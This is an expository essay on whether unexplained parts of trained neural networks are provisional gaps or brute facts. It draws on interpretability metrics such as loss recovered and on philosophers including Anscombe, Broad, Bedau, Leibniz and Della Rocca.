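# Brute facts and provisional gaps in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

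## What it means for part of a network to resist explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of trained neural networks produce their outputs. Its explanations are incomplete. A component may have no known function, an approximation may have an error that nobody can account for, or the network may do something that its explained parts do not predict. The residue of an explanation is whatever it leaves unexplained, regardless of the cause.

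An unexplained part of a network may be a gap that better methods will close, or it may be a brute fact, the philosophers' term for a fact that has no explanation. The two look alike to researchers, but it makes sense to keep looking for an explanation only if the part is a gap. Philosophers who write about brute facts mostly discuss consciousness, physical laws and necessity, and interpretability researchers rarely use the term, so applying it to parts of a network means extrapolating from both literatures.

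### Weights, activations and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. It then uses these lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

The weights are the numbers that determine what a network computes. They stay fixed after training, and a large model has many billions of them. Activations are the intermediate results, and they change with every input. A layer is one stage of the calculation. The simplest kind multiplies the incoming activations x by a table of weights W, adds further weights b, and applies a fixed function f to each result, so the outgoing activations are h = f(Wx + b). A common choice of f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is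 one entry in h.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, then brings over a corresponding mixture of the information at those positions. An MLP is a short stack of plain layers that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs both add their results to a running total for each position, which passes to the next layer.

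Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how bad the outputs are; for a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Gradient descent computes how the loss L would change if each weight w moved a little, then moves w slightly in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. It repeats this on fresh batches of data. Nobody assigns a role to a head or a neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process. Components nonetheless develop specialised roles, which programmers do not usually anticipate, according to Kästner and Crook in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*.

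### What a mechanistic explanation claims

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour by describing its internal parts, what each does and how they interact. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the term in the sense philosophers of biology gave it. In that sense, even an accurate list of regularities between inputs and outputs is not a mechanistic explanation, because it leaves out the causal structure that produces them.

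Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of explaining a network into decomposing it, describing what the pieces do, and testing the descriptions. Decomposition is hard because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread across more than one layer. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activation space rather than as a single neuron.

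Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving the network at its joints. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true set of joints, and argue that the best decomposition depends on the researcher's goal, which might be, for example, to control outputs or to detect deception. If they are right, what is left unexplained depends on how the network is divided. A neuron that makes no sense alone may make sense as part of something larger, so researchers should try other decompositions before calling it inexplicable.

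Researchers usually test a description by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what changes. They compute the common scores for how complete an explanation is from ablation and from direct comparison of activations.

One score is the share of loss recovered. The researcher swaps part of the network for the explained version of it and computes

(loss with the part ablated − loss with the explained version) ÷ (loss with the part ablated − loss of the full model).

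The percentage of loss that an explanation recovers means little without knowing the baseline. Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0, ablating the part raises it to 5.0, and replacing the part with its explained version gives 3.2. The explanation has recovered 1.8 of the 2.0 increase, or 90%. If a harsher method of ablation raises the loss to 11.0 instead, the same explanation recovers 7.8 of 8.0, or 97.5%, even though we have learned nothing new about the network.

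Another score measures agreement with the full model. The researcher keeps only the parts that the explanation names, ablates the rest, and counts how often the reduced network gives the same top answer as the full model. Because the score is an average, the two can agree on 99% of inputs and still disagree on every input of one rare type.

The last measure is the size of the error term. If x is the list of actual activations and x̂ is the explanation's reconstruction of it, the error is e = x − x̂, and the researcher reports how large e is compared with the variation in x. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned features, leave this kind of error.

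An explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its method. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and a program that looks up the answer in a table give the same answer for every product in the table. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate activations also match at each layer. Loss recovered and agreement after ablation measure behavioural faithfulness. The error term e measures a mismatch in internal activations, but usually at only one place, and a small e does not prove that the network uses the pieces that make up x̂. All of these numbers measure how much is unexplained but not what it consists of, so an unexplained 3% could be an undiscovered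 mechanism or clutter.

### Known arithmetic, unknown algorithm

What makes any residue puzzling is that nothing in a network is out of reach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers have the weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene on any activation at any moment. They compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will. Given the weights and the input, every activation follows by arithmetic. (The random draw by which a chatbot picks its next word comes after the network has finished its sums.)

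If someone asks why a neuron has the value 0.73 on a certain sentence, a complete answer is that its incoming activations, multiplied by the weights and added up, come to 0.73. This answer is true but nearly useless, because the same kind of answer exists for every neuron in every network, and it doesn't help anyone predict the neuron's value on the next sentence without running the whole calculation again.

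David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in 1982 that a machine that processes information needs analysis at three levels. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a shop till, the computational level is addition, because a bill is a sum; the algorithmic level is adding digits in columns with carrying; the implementation level is cogs or transistors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a network's matrix multiplications and its hardware at the implementation level, and hold that researchers already know essentially everything formal about that level. Researchers lack an understanding of the higher levels, above all the algorithmic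 one.

The arithmetic of a network explains every activation, so no activation is brute in the sense of having no explanation at all. The question about bruteness is therefore whether some fact about a network has no explanation at the algorithmic level.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since an explanation exploits regularities in data so that one can reproduce the data from something shorter. For example, an equation and a starting point are enough to reproduce a pendulum's positions over an hour, but a random sequence can't be shortened this way. They add that compression isn't sufficient for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. But if compression is necessary, part of a network could resist algorithmic explanation because its weights contain no regularity to exploit, rather than because researchers have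 failed to find one.

### Brute for now, or brute for good

Vintiadis (2018), in *There is Nothing (Really) Wrong with Emergent Brute Facts*, adopts the philosopher Eric Barnes's distinction between epistemically and ontologically brute facts, which is the most important distinction here. A fact is epistemically brute if nobody currently has an explanation for it, though one may exist. It is ontologically brute if no explanation exists, "even from God's point of view".

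The gas laws were once epistemically brute but never ontologically brute. Experimenters established that a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks at constant temperature, and that a gas expands as it warms at constant pressure. For a long time they could state these laws but not explain why they held. Physicists then used kinetic theory to derive them from the motion of molecules striking the walls of the container.

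Vintiadis adds the case of a fact that has an explanation humans cannot understand. She calls such a fact "mysterian", after the philosophers who think consciousness is like that. A neural network could provide a more modest example if its behavior were explained by an algorithm with a million interlocking steps, too many for any person ever to hold in mind. The algorithm would still be an explanation. Willert's *Brute Facts*, a review of the essay collection of the same name, credits Elanor Taylor with a definition that explicitly excludes such cases from ontological bruteness. For Taylor, a brute fact has no possible explanation, and the reason must not be the limits of some person or species.

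In practice, it is hard to tell ontologically brute facts from epistemically brute ones. Willert notes that many facts once thought to be ontologically brute proved to be only epistemically so, and that anyone who claims to have found a real one should explain how they can tell. The British emergentists of the early twentieth century made this mistake about chemistry, often citing chemical phenomena as novelties that not even an ideal observer could have predicted from physics. In a footnote, Vintiadis warns against the related mistake of taking the limits of an explanatory tool for the limits of the world. That warning applies to interpretability, where the tools are a few years old and known to be imperfect.

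Vintiadis thinks it inappropriate to insist that there must be an explanation when the best investigations find none and nobody has any idea what one would look like, so she does not require us to suspend judgement forever. Taylor argues that lacking an explanation is never enough, and that calling a fact brute requires positive scientific support. Taylor's stricter standard seems to fit networks better. Vintiadis has consciousness in mind, where arguably nobody has any idea what an explanation would look like. But researchers have explained some attention heads and know quite well what an explanation of another would look like.

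The principle of sufficient reason (PSR) underlies the dispute. It is the claim that every fact, or every fact of some stated kind, has an explanation. Willert gives the everyday example of someone whose mother doesn't turn up at the cinema. That person thinks of traffic or a mix-up over dates, and never that her absence has no reason.

Discovering that a fact about a network is brute would not be a failure. In *Explaining Brute Facts*, Barnes (1994) rejects the view that a brute fact is a scientific mystery, a place where understanding is lacking. In *Understanding brute facts*, Fahrbach (2005) argues that people gain something by learning that a fact is brute, even though they don't gain an explanation. An interpretability team that learned that a fact about a component was brute could also stop spending months trying to explain it.

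### Sketches and black boxes

The philosophy of mechanisms has a more exact idea of a closable gap. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In a diagram of a mechanism as A → B → C, the letters are stages and the arrows stand for activities. A complete description has no break between set-up and finish. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap at that arrow.

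An account with such breaks is a mechanism sketch. It contains black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill, and so it shows where work remains. Craver later used "filler terms" for words that sound like an explanation but only stand in for a black box. "Encodes", "processes" and "inhibits" can all be filler terms. In the sentence "this MLP processes the subject's name", "processes" is a filler term until someone says what the processing consists of.

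Machamer and colleagues use protein synthesis to illustrate how a sketch gets filled in. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a scheme that covered the energy supply and the site of assembly but had no step that ordered the amino acids. James Watson's 1954 scheme included such a step, in which amino acids dropped into differently shaped holes in RNA. His scheme was intelligible and fitted the evidence of the day, but it was wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where the cell assembles its proteins, turned out to be much alike across species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins. Messenger RNA and transfer RNA actually set the order, through hydrogen bonds between their bases.

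A provisional gap is a residue that has an explanation of the kind sought, but one that current methods have not found. Until someone finds it, the residue is epistemically brute, meaning that it has no known explanation. Some epistemically brute facts may have no explanation to find, so they are not all necessarily provisional gaps. Calling a residue a provisional gap is therefore a prediction that an explanation exists, and only finding the explanation fully confirms it.

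The comparison with biology is limited because Zamecnik's sketch lacked molecules that nobody had yet identified, whereas a network has no missing entities or arrows at its lowest level. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes an image classifier in Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, as an unbroken chain from the set-up (initial parameters and an image) through filtering and pooling to the finish (a probability for each class). Breaks appear only when one tries to redescribe this chain in terms of features and algorithms. Even in biology, explanation stops at components that a field accepts without further question, and facts that a field takes as given in this way are relatively brute.

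### Four questions in one "why"

"Why is this component like this?" can ask for different things. Williams and colleagues mention functional, mechanistic and contrastive explanations as separate kinds, and a trained network also has a history. Together these give four questions:

1. What does the component do?
2. How does it do it?
3. How did it come to be?
4. Why is it this way and not another?

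An example from Kästner and Crook shows how much the answers can differ. CLIP is a network trained to predict which text accompanied which image on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this. They then looked inside the network and found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

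That finding describes what the neurons do, which is enough to explain the mistake and predict others like it. Explaining how they do it would require tracing which earlier features feed them and through which weights. They presumably formed during training because pictures of phones and pictures of the word "phone" tended to appear with similar captions, so one response to both lowered the loss. Why such a response sits in one particular neuron and not in its neighbour is a separate question, and the only answer may be the random seed. This number fixes the pseudorandom choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

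Anyone who calls part of a network "brute" or a "gap" has to specify which of the four questions they mean. The completeness scores help with only some of these questions, because they test accounts of what the parts do and how they do it. An explanation of CLIP could recover 100% of the loss without explaining how those neurons arose or why they are located where they are.

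## Brute facts in layers

Some philosophers tie brute facts to levels. G. E. M. Anscombe, a British philosopher of action and ethics, held that one fact can be brute relative to another if we can cite the first to justify a claim about the second. The British emergentists made the stronger claim that when matter reaches a certain complexity, new laws appear that nothing about the simpler parts explains. Of these two ideas, only Anscombe's carries over fairly well to neural networks.

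### Potatoes and money

Anscombe (1958), in *On Brute Facts*, describes a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer. The grocer delivers them and sends a bill, and the customer now owes him money. The debt consists only in the order, the delivery and the bill. Yet those facts don't guarantee a debt. If the two were acting in an amateur film, the same things could happen without anyone owing anything, even if the customer then ate the potatoes.

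Anscombe calls the delivery brute relative to the debt because the debt holds in virtue of the delivery. The grocer supplied the potatoes in virtue of carting them to the house and leaving them there, so the carting is in turn brute relative to the supplying. The debt is itself brute relative to whether the customer is solvent. Anscombe declines to ask whether anything is brute relative to the carting.

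The grocer's delivery of the potatoes is "brute" in the sense that someone who has to justify the claim about the debt can normally cite the delivery and stop there. The delivery still has an explanation, which is that the customer ordered the potatoes.

Talk of debts makes sense only where people buy and sell, although a statement about a debt doesn't describe that institution. Even there, a delivery creates a debt only in normal circumstances. Nobody can list the abnormal ones in advance, because for any special context one can imagine a further context that again changes whether the debt exists. Anscombe holds that we can still know what we owe, since we need a reason before considering exceptions.

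John Searle later developed Anscombe's idea into a division between institutional facts, which depend on human agreement, and brute physical facts, which do not. The snow on Mount Everest would be there whatever people agreed on, but a piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money. Money still depends on something physical, if only an electronic record. Searle's layers therefore end in physical facts, whereas Anscombe leaves open whether hers do.

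### New laws at each level

In *The Order of Empirical Qualities*, a chapter of *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), Samuel Alexander held that physical and chemical processes of a certain complexity have the quality of life, and that living processes of a certain complexity have consciousness. In his view, each new quality arises from the level below but cannot be explained. Investigators must accept it under "the compulsion of brute empirical fact" or, as he preferred to put it, with "natural piety", which became the best-known phrase of the emergentist view.

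C. D. Broad turned this attitude into a definition in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). A whole's characteristic behaviour is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how its parts behave alone and in other arrangements. If someone could, it is mechanistic. Broad accepted that in both cases the parts and their arrangement fix the behaviour, so any whole built the same way will act the same way.

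Such a deduction needs a law of composition as well as facts about the parts. Broad's simplest example is two taps. Even if we know how much water each delivers per minute when it runs alone, we can't deduce that both together will deliver the sum, and they probably won't if they share a pipe. Physicists had found one simple law of composition for the motion of all sorts of bodies, but Broad thought that chemists had no equivalent. In his view, they had to study silver chloride itself to learn its properties, because no amount of work on silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal them.

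He called a law that links one level to the next in this way "trans-ordinal". Chemists can discover such a law only after observing an instance of it, but they can then use it to predict and control things, as they would any other law.

Broad distinguished emergence from mere difficulty by imagining a mathematical archangel, a being with unlimited mathematical skill who can see atoms. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could work out which elements combine, and in what proportions, without ever seeing a sample. If chemistry is emergent, the archangel could predict no more than we can. Broad thought that in either case it could not deduce facts such as what ammonia smells like, even if it could deduce ammonia's structure and the changes ammonia causes in the nose.

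He was careful about chemistry itself, writing that apparent emergence in the physical world might always be due to our poor knowledge of microscopic structure or to our mathematical incompetence. Vintiadis cites the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's view that British emergentism fell because the empirical evidence went against it, not because of any conceptual mistake.

### Accepting a brute fact

Vintiadis nonetheless thinks some emergent facts are ontologically brute, and she answers three objections. One is that physicalism is simpler because it confines brute facts to physics. She replies that simplicity helps us choose between theories that both explain something, but that physicalists have no theory that explains consciousness.

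Another objection, from Galen Strawson, is that emergence cannot be brute, because if Y really arises from X, something about X must be enough to produce Y. Vintiadis answers that emergentists explain Y by X together with a trans-ordinal law, so Y is not brute, but the law is. She borrows David Chalmers's comparison that a basic law tying conscious states to physical states would be no more brute than the law of gravitational attraction.

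The last objection is that science has explained so many supposedly irreducible things that it will probably explain the rest. Vintiadis responds that this record leaves out the cases in dispute. She concludes that the evidence now favours bruteness, since nobody has even a plausible model of how the brain produces consciousness, but she allows that she might be wrong and that research should go on. Her first two replies show only that emergent brute facts are possible, so the case that any exist depends on consciousness and on how hopeless the search for an explanation seems.

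If she is right, we would still lack the explanation we wanted, but there would be nothing left to discover. Fahrbach uses an example to show what people gain by accepting this. Smith asks why a fact F holds, which shows a gap in his understanding. Fahrbach thinks that learning F has no explanation closes this gap. Barnes had gone further and claimed that saying a fact is brute explains it. *Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* contains a convincing criticism of both views: Smith has replaced a false belief with a true one, so he knows more about the world, but he still doesn't understand why F holds.

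Accepting a fact as brute also has a drawback. Fahrbach defends Michael Friedman's theory that science improves our understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept as brute. On that theory, each brute fact researchers accept adds to the number they want to reduce, so they need a good reason to accept one.

### A network, level by level

Wiseman (2020) describes Anscombe's relation as holding between facts and descriptions of human affairs, and Broad wrote about chemicals and organisms. Applying either idea to a neural network therefore extends the original work. Suppose that a language model reliably closes the brackets it opens, and that researchers have worked out how.

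| Level | A fact at this level | Where to look for its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model gives ")" a high probability when a bracket is open | The algorithm |
| Algorithm | A feature tracks the number of open brackets | The weights that write and read the feature |
| Weights | One of those weights is 0.8 | The training history |
| Hardware arithmetic | A chip multiplies 0.8 by 1.5 and gets 1.2 | Arithmetic and the chip's design |
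| Training history | Most brackets in the training text were closed | The habits of the people who wrote it |

Anscombe's relation also holds between facts about a model's activations and claims about the algorithm it runs. Suppose that a certain activation rises by a fixed amount at each "(" and falls by the same amount at each ")", and that later layers use it to determine when the model writes ")". These facts are enough to make it true that the model keeps count of open brackets. They are brute relative to the claim about counting, just as the delivery in Anscombe's example is brute relative to the debt.

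The exceptions carry over too. A smiley made from a colon and a bracket lowers the activation although no bracket was open, so the activation no longer gives the number of open brackets. Researchers could list smileys as an exception, and then numbered lists written "1)", but they couldn't list every such context in advance. The same is true of any label for what a component does, such as "detects dogs" or "copies names". The label holds only for a normal range of inputs, which it doesn't describe.

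Some descriptions of behaviour also rely on institutions in Searle's sense. If a shop's chatbot writes "we will refund you", whether the shop has made a promise depends on law and custom, and no one could settle that by studying the chatbot's weights.

Someone working out the algorithm takes the weights as given, so for that person the value 0.8 is relatively brute. Its explanation lies in the many small updates by which gradient descent arrived at it. The lower level, the hardware, doesn't explain the value, because the chip could have stored 0.3 just as well. The training history is a cause of the weights, not something they are made of, so the levels don't form a single series in which each explains the one above.

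Broad's kind of bruteness would require a trans-ordinal law somewhere in the table. There would have to be a step at which his archangel, knowing everything about one level, could not deduce the next without having observed examples. No step is like that:

- Engineers design chips so that the arithmetic follows from the electronics.
- Given the weights and an input, the probabilities of the next token follow by arithmetic.
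- Given the starting weights, the data and the update rule, the final weights follow by arithmetic as well. (Strictly, one also needs the order in which the chips add their numbers, since rounding makes tiny differences.)

The law of composition, which Broad thought chemists lacked, is in the network's program, because programmers chose how the parts combine. Broad's example of a mechanistic whole was a clock, because someone who had never seen one could predict its behaviour from its construction. Similarly, someone who had never seen a language model produce a word could in principle work out its next word with pencil and paper, given the weights and an enormous amount of time. Developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, but this is a difficulty of calculation, which Broad set aside as trivial for his purpose.

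The algorithm is the least obvious case, because a list of activations doesn't include a description of the algorithm. But if the model does count brackets, the activations make that true, without any extra law connecting the two. If no algorithmic description is true, there is nothing at that level for the archangel to deduce.

Vintiadis's argument from the evidence doesn't apply to neural networks either, because anyone who runs a model derives its output from its weights. If a network were conscious, Broad would presumably treat its experiences as he treated the smell of ammonia, but we could still compute its outputs.

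### Derivable, but only by simulation

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) offers a more modest notion of emergence and lists connectionist modelling, an older name for work with neural networks, among the sciences that already use it. He found stronger kinds of emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to scientists. He noted that defenders of these stronger kinds kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most about twenty-five years old.

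His definition concerns a system S made of small parts, with a rule D that fixes how the states of the parts change. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if one can derive P from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D again and again and seeing what happens. External conditions include the starting state and anything that enters from outside.

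Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, which John Conway devised on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After watching it for four steps, anyone can say that in 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells, provided nothing gets in its way. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off debris and gliders. Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to let it run. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

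When a network processes a text, the parts are the activations, D is the calculation that the weights define, and the text is the external condition. Running the network is the simulation. A single pass is short because it has as many steps as the network has layers. A chatbot's long answer takes a longer calculation, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

Training also fits the definition, perhaps better. The changing states are the weights, D is the gradient descent update, and the external conditions are the starting weights and the batches of data. Nobody knows how to find a large network's exact final weights without running the training.

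Simulation also becomes unworkable for establishing general claims. In a footnote, Bedau extends his definition to laws derivable only by simulating many starting conditions. "This model always closes its brackets" would be such a law if there were no shorter way to derive it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible texts of ten tokens, and nobody can run the model on all of them. A researcher who knew that the model counts brackets could establish the claim for a great many of these texts at once.

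Not all of a network's behaviour is therefore weakly emergent. If researchers find an algorithm that predicts a behaviour without running the network, that behaviour is like the glider. Weak emergence is the closest fit for the remaining behaviour, if no such algorithm exists for it.

A result that can be found only by simulation may still have an explanation. Bedau warns that a simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey, and can hide a simpler large-scale explanation of the same result. Suppose a long run of the Game of Life happens to produce a glider gun, a pattern that sends out gliders forever. Perhaps only simulation could show that the gun would form, but once formed, it explains why the number of live cells keeps growing. Similarly, researchers may have to run a model many times to discover that it counts brackets, but they can then use the counting to explain much of what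 it does.

Philosophers also dispute whether weak emergence is a fact about the world or about us. Bedau insists that it is about the world, because it depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. On his view, even a perfect calculator would have to simulate the system, only faster. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection, from Jessica Wilson among others, that a notion defined by what one can't derive can only be epistemic, and sets out a metaphysical reading in reply. Bedau's definition does seem to be about the system, but the evidence for applying it is usually that nobody has found a shortcut, which supports only epistemic bruteness. Establishing more would require a proof that no shortcut exists.

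### Whether the question only moves

A sceptic could say that relative bruteness isn't bruteness. If the training history explains the weight of 0.8, then the weight has an explanation, and calling it brute for the person studying the algorithm only leaves someone else to give that explanation. Even Vintiadis's emergent facts are no longer brute once we include the laws that connect them to their base.

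The objection is right that calling a fact "relatively brute" should not imply that it has no explanation at all. But there may be no explanation of the kind people are looking for. Suppose a traffic engineer wants to know what purpose a sharp bend in a road serves. If the road bends only because it once ran around a farmer's field, the engineer won't find a purpose by studying traffic, although a local historian could explain the bend.

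For one sort of fact about networks, we can prove that no explanation exists at a given level. Suppose a layer h = f(Wx + b) has a neuron 5 that responds to open brackets and a neuron 6 that responds to commas. We can swap the two neurons by exchanging rows 5 and 6 of W, entries 5 and 6 of b, and columns 5 and 6 of the next layer's weight matrix. Neuron 6 now responds to open brackets and neuron 5 to commas, but the network's output is the same for every input. Any algorithm that correctly describes the original network also describes the altered one, apart from the numbering, so no account of the algorithm could explain why the bracket neuron is number 5 and not number 6. The explanation is in the training history, where the two neurons started with different random weights.

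This proof works because the exchange doesn't change what the network does. If removing a component changes the outputs, however, there may well be an algorithmic account of its effect. Taylor's demand for positive support applies to relative bruteness too, so a failed search for such an account isn't enough to show that the component is relatively brute, and it may be a provisional gap.

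## The principle of sufficient reason

A researcher who believes that a puzzling component must have an explanation, even though nobody has found it, could defend that belief with the principle of sufficient reason (PSR), the principle that every fact has an explanation. If that is true, nothing about the component is ontologically brute. But philosophers disagree about whether any of the principle's many versions is true, and none of the classical versions guarantees the kind of explanation that interpretability researchers want.

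### Versions of the principle

In symbols, the simplest form of the PSR is ∀x ∃y Ryx, where x can be any fact and Ryx means that y is a sufficient reason for x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) describes it as a family of principles, because one can restrict what x ranges over and can understand R in different ways. The main options for x are:

- **Every truth.** The truths of mathematics need a reason, and so does the fact that it rained in Geneva yesterday.
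- **Every contingent truth**, meaning every truth that could have been false. The rain needs a reason, but 7 + 5 = 12 does not.
- **Every event.** Whatever happens has a reason, which people usually take to be a cause. A standing fact, such as the number of dimensions of space, needs none.

A sufficient reason can be strong or weak. A strong reason necessitates the fact it explains, so the fact can't be false while the reason holds, just as the conclusion of a proof can't be false while its premises are true. A weak reason only makes the fact intelligible. For example, decades of heavy smoking explain a man's lung cancer, although most heavy smokers never get it.

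Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz named the principle. In the *Monadology* (1714) he wrote that no fact is real and no assertion true without a sufficient reason "why it is thus and not otherwise", and added that most of the time we cannot know these reasons. His theory of truth explains why we can't. He held that a statement is true when the concept of its subject contains the concept of its predicate, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". He applied this even to history, so that the concept of Caesar contains crossing the Rubicon. We can prove a necessary truth by replacing its terms with their definitions until we reach an identity, but for a contingent truth this process never ends. Leibniz thought that only God can see how the concept of Caesar contains the crossing, but that the principle still holds because the connection exists whether or not we can know it.

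Baruch Spinoza put forward a similar principle in his *Ethics* some decades earlier, and he held that if a thing doesn't exist, there must also be a reason why. A square circle doesn't exist because its nature is contradictory. The reason a particular triangle exists, or doesn't, lies in "the order of the whole of corporeal Nature".

Leibniz also gave an inductive argument for the PSR. We know of many facts that have a reason and none that lack one, so it is reasonable to suppose that the rest have reasons too. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because anyone who fails to find a reason can suppose that it is hidden, so hardly anything would count as a known exception. David Hume objected to attempts to prove the principle for causes. He argued that we can conceive of something beginning to exist without a cause, so denying that it must have one involves no contradiction.

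### From a balance to existence itself

Michael Della Rocca, a philosopher at Yale, gave a new argument for the principle in *PSR* (2010). He starts from cases in which almost everyone rejects inexplicable facts. In one example, from Archimedes, equal weights hang at equal distances on the two arms of a balance. We conclude that the balance will stay level because there is no reason for it to tip one way rather than the other.

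Another comes from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. A surgeon divides A's brain and puts the halves into two new bodies. The resulting people, B and C, both have A's memories and character. A can't be identical to both, because B and C are two different people. It would be arbitrary if A were B and not C, so Parfit concludes that A is neither.

Della Rocca calls these explicability arguments. They reject a situation because it would be inexplicable. In *Adventures in Rationalism*, where he restates the argument, he moves from these cases to more general ones. Philosophers ask what makes a series of events a causal series, and most would not accept "nothing" as an answer. Della Rocca thinks we can ask in the same way what makes an existing thing exist. If we insist on an answer here too, we are assuming that everything that exists has an explanation, which is a version of the PSR.

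Anyone who accepts the early cases but not the last one has to draw a line between them. They may have a reason for where they draw it, but Della Rocca has looked for one and found none. If they have no reason, the position of the line is itself a brute fact. Della Rocca argues that a critic of the PSR can't appeal to a brute fact, because the dispute is about whether brute facts exist.

*Are There Ungrounded Truths?* (2013), a handout for a Harvard metaphysics seminar, concludes that this argument isn't valid as it stands. At most, it shows that critics cannot defend their line without begging the question, but the line could still be in the right place. To rule that out, Della Rocca needs the further premise that a position can be true only if someone can defend it without begging the question. The handout also observes that critics can use his method against him. If he may dismiss their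 intuition that existence needs no explanation, they may dismiss his intuitions about the early cases.

The balance also supports Della Rocca less than it seems to, because we can show that it will stay level without a general objection to brute facts. The two weights exert equal and opposite turning forces, so the result follows from the laws of mechanics. Similarly, if two neurons in a layer start training with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, ordinary gradient descent changes both in the same way at every step, so they remain copies of each other. The update rule is enough to prove this, and we don't need to argue that they stay alike because there is no reason for them to differ. This is one reason why engineers start training from random weights. Parfit's case is harder to treat this way because nobody has a comparable law for personal identity.

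Della Rocca has since defended a different argument, which he takes from Leibniz. A requisite of a thing is a condition it needs to exist. Leibniz holds that if all of a thing's requisites are in place, the thing exists, so together they are its sufficient reason. This step seems to assume the PSR, since a believer in brute facts will say that a thing could fail to exist even with all its requisites in place. In *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Della Rocca (2023) claims to support the step without begging the question. According to *No Easy Road To PSR* (2024), his defence fails because he counts "not brutely failing to exist" as a non-trivial requisite of each thing.

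### Whether the principle makes every truth necessary

Many philosophers reject the PSR because of what follows from it. Peter van Inwagen argued that if every truth has a sufficient reason, then nothing could have been otherwise. Della Rocca sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Suppose that every truth has a reason that necessitates it, and that some truths are contingent.
2. Let C be the conjunction of all contingent truths: it rained in Geneva yesterday, and Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and so on. C is contingent too, because it would have been false if any of its parts had been false.
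3. By the PSR, C has a reason. Call it R.
4. If R is necessary, then so is C, since whatever a necessary truth necessitates is itself necessary. (In symbols, □R and □(R → C) together give □C.) This contradicts step 2.
5. If R is contingent, it is one of the truths in C. R explains C and therefore explains each part of C, including R. But a contingent truth can't explain itself.
6. R must be either necessary or contingent, and both lead to a contradiction. So if every truth has such a reason, no truth is contingent.

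If this is right, then yesterday's rain was as unavoidable as 7 + 5 = 12, and nobody could ever have acted differently. Many commentators think Spinoza accepted this conclusion, though some disagree. Della Rocca would rather accept it than give up the PSR, while van Inwagen rejects the principle.

Step 5 is open to question. It relies on the principle that whatever explains a conjunction explains each of its parts. Blado (2024), in *The PSR and the Nature of Explanation*, calls this the distribution principle and thinks there are reasons to reject it. The Harvard handout criticizes a version of the step that uses grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds. That version must assume that a conjunction grounds its parts, but it seems more natural to say that a conjunction holds because its parts do. The handout also notes that C might be grounded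 in many contingent facts together, with no single R among them, in which case no contradiction follows.

### Weaker reasons and autonomous facts

Another reply is to deny that a reason must necessitate what it explains. If a woman takes a train because she wants to see her mother, her wish explains the journey, although she could have had the same wish and stayed at home. Pruss (2006), in *The Principle of Sufficient Reason*, defends the PSR for contingent truths and doesn't require an explanation to rule out every alternative. If he is right, a necessary R could explain C while C remained contingent, and step 4 would fail.

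But her wish doesn't explain why she went rather than stayed, since she would have had it either way. Leibniz wanted reasons why things are as they are "and not otherwise". On the weaker notion, every contingent fact can have an explanation even if there is often no explanation of why one thing happened rather than another possibility.

Shamik Dasgupta (2016) restricts the principle differently, by exempting facts that are not apt for explanation at all, which he calls autonomous. He compares them with definitions, such as that a bachelor is an unmarried man, which are not the sort of thing one can prove. His candidates are facts about what is essential to a thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle is that every fact apt for grounding is grounded by some facts, each of which is autonomous. Chains of explanation can then end in autonomous facts, which are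 not brute because a brute fact is apt for explanation and lacks one.

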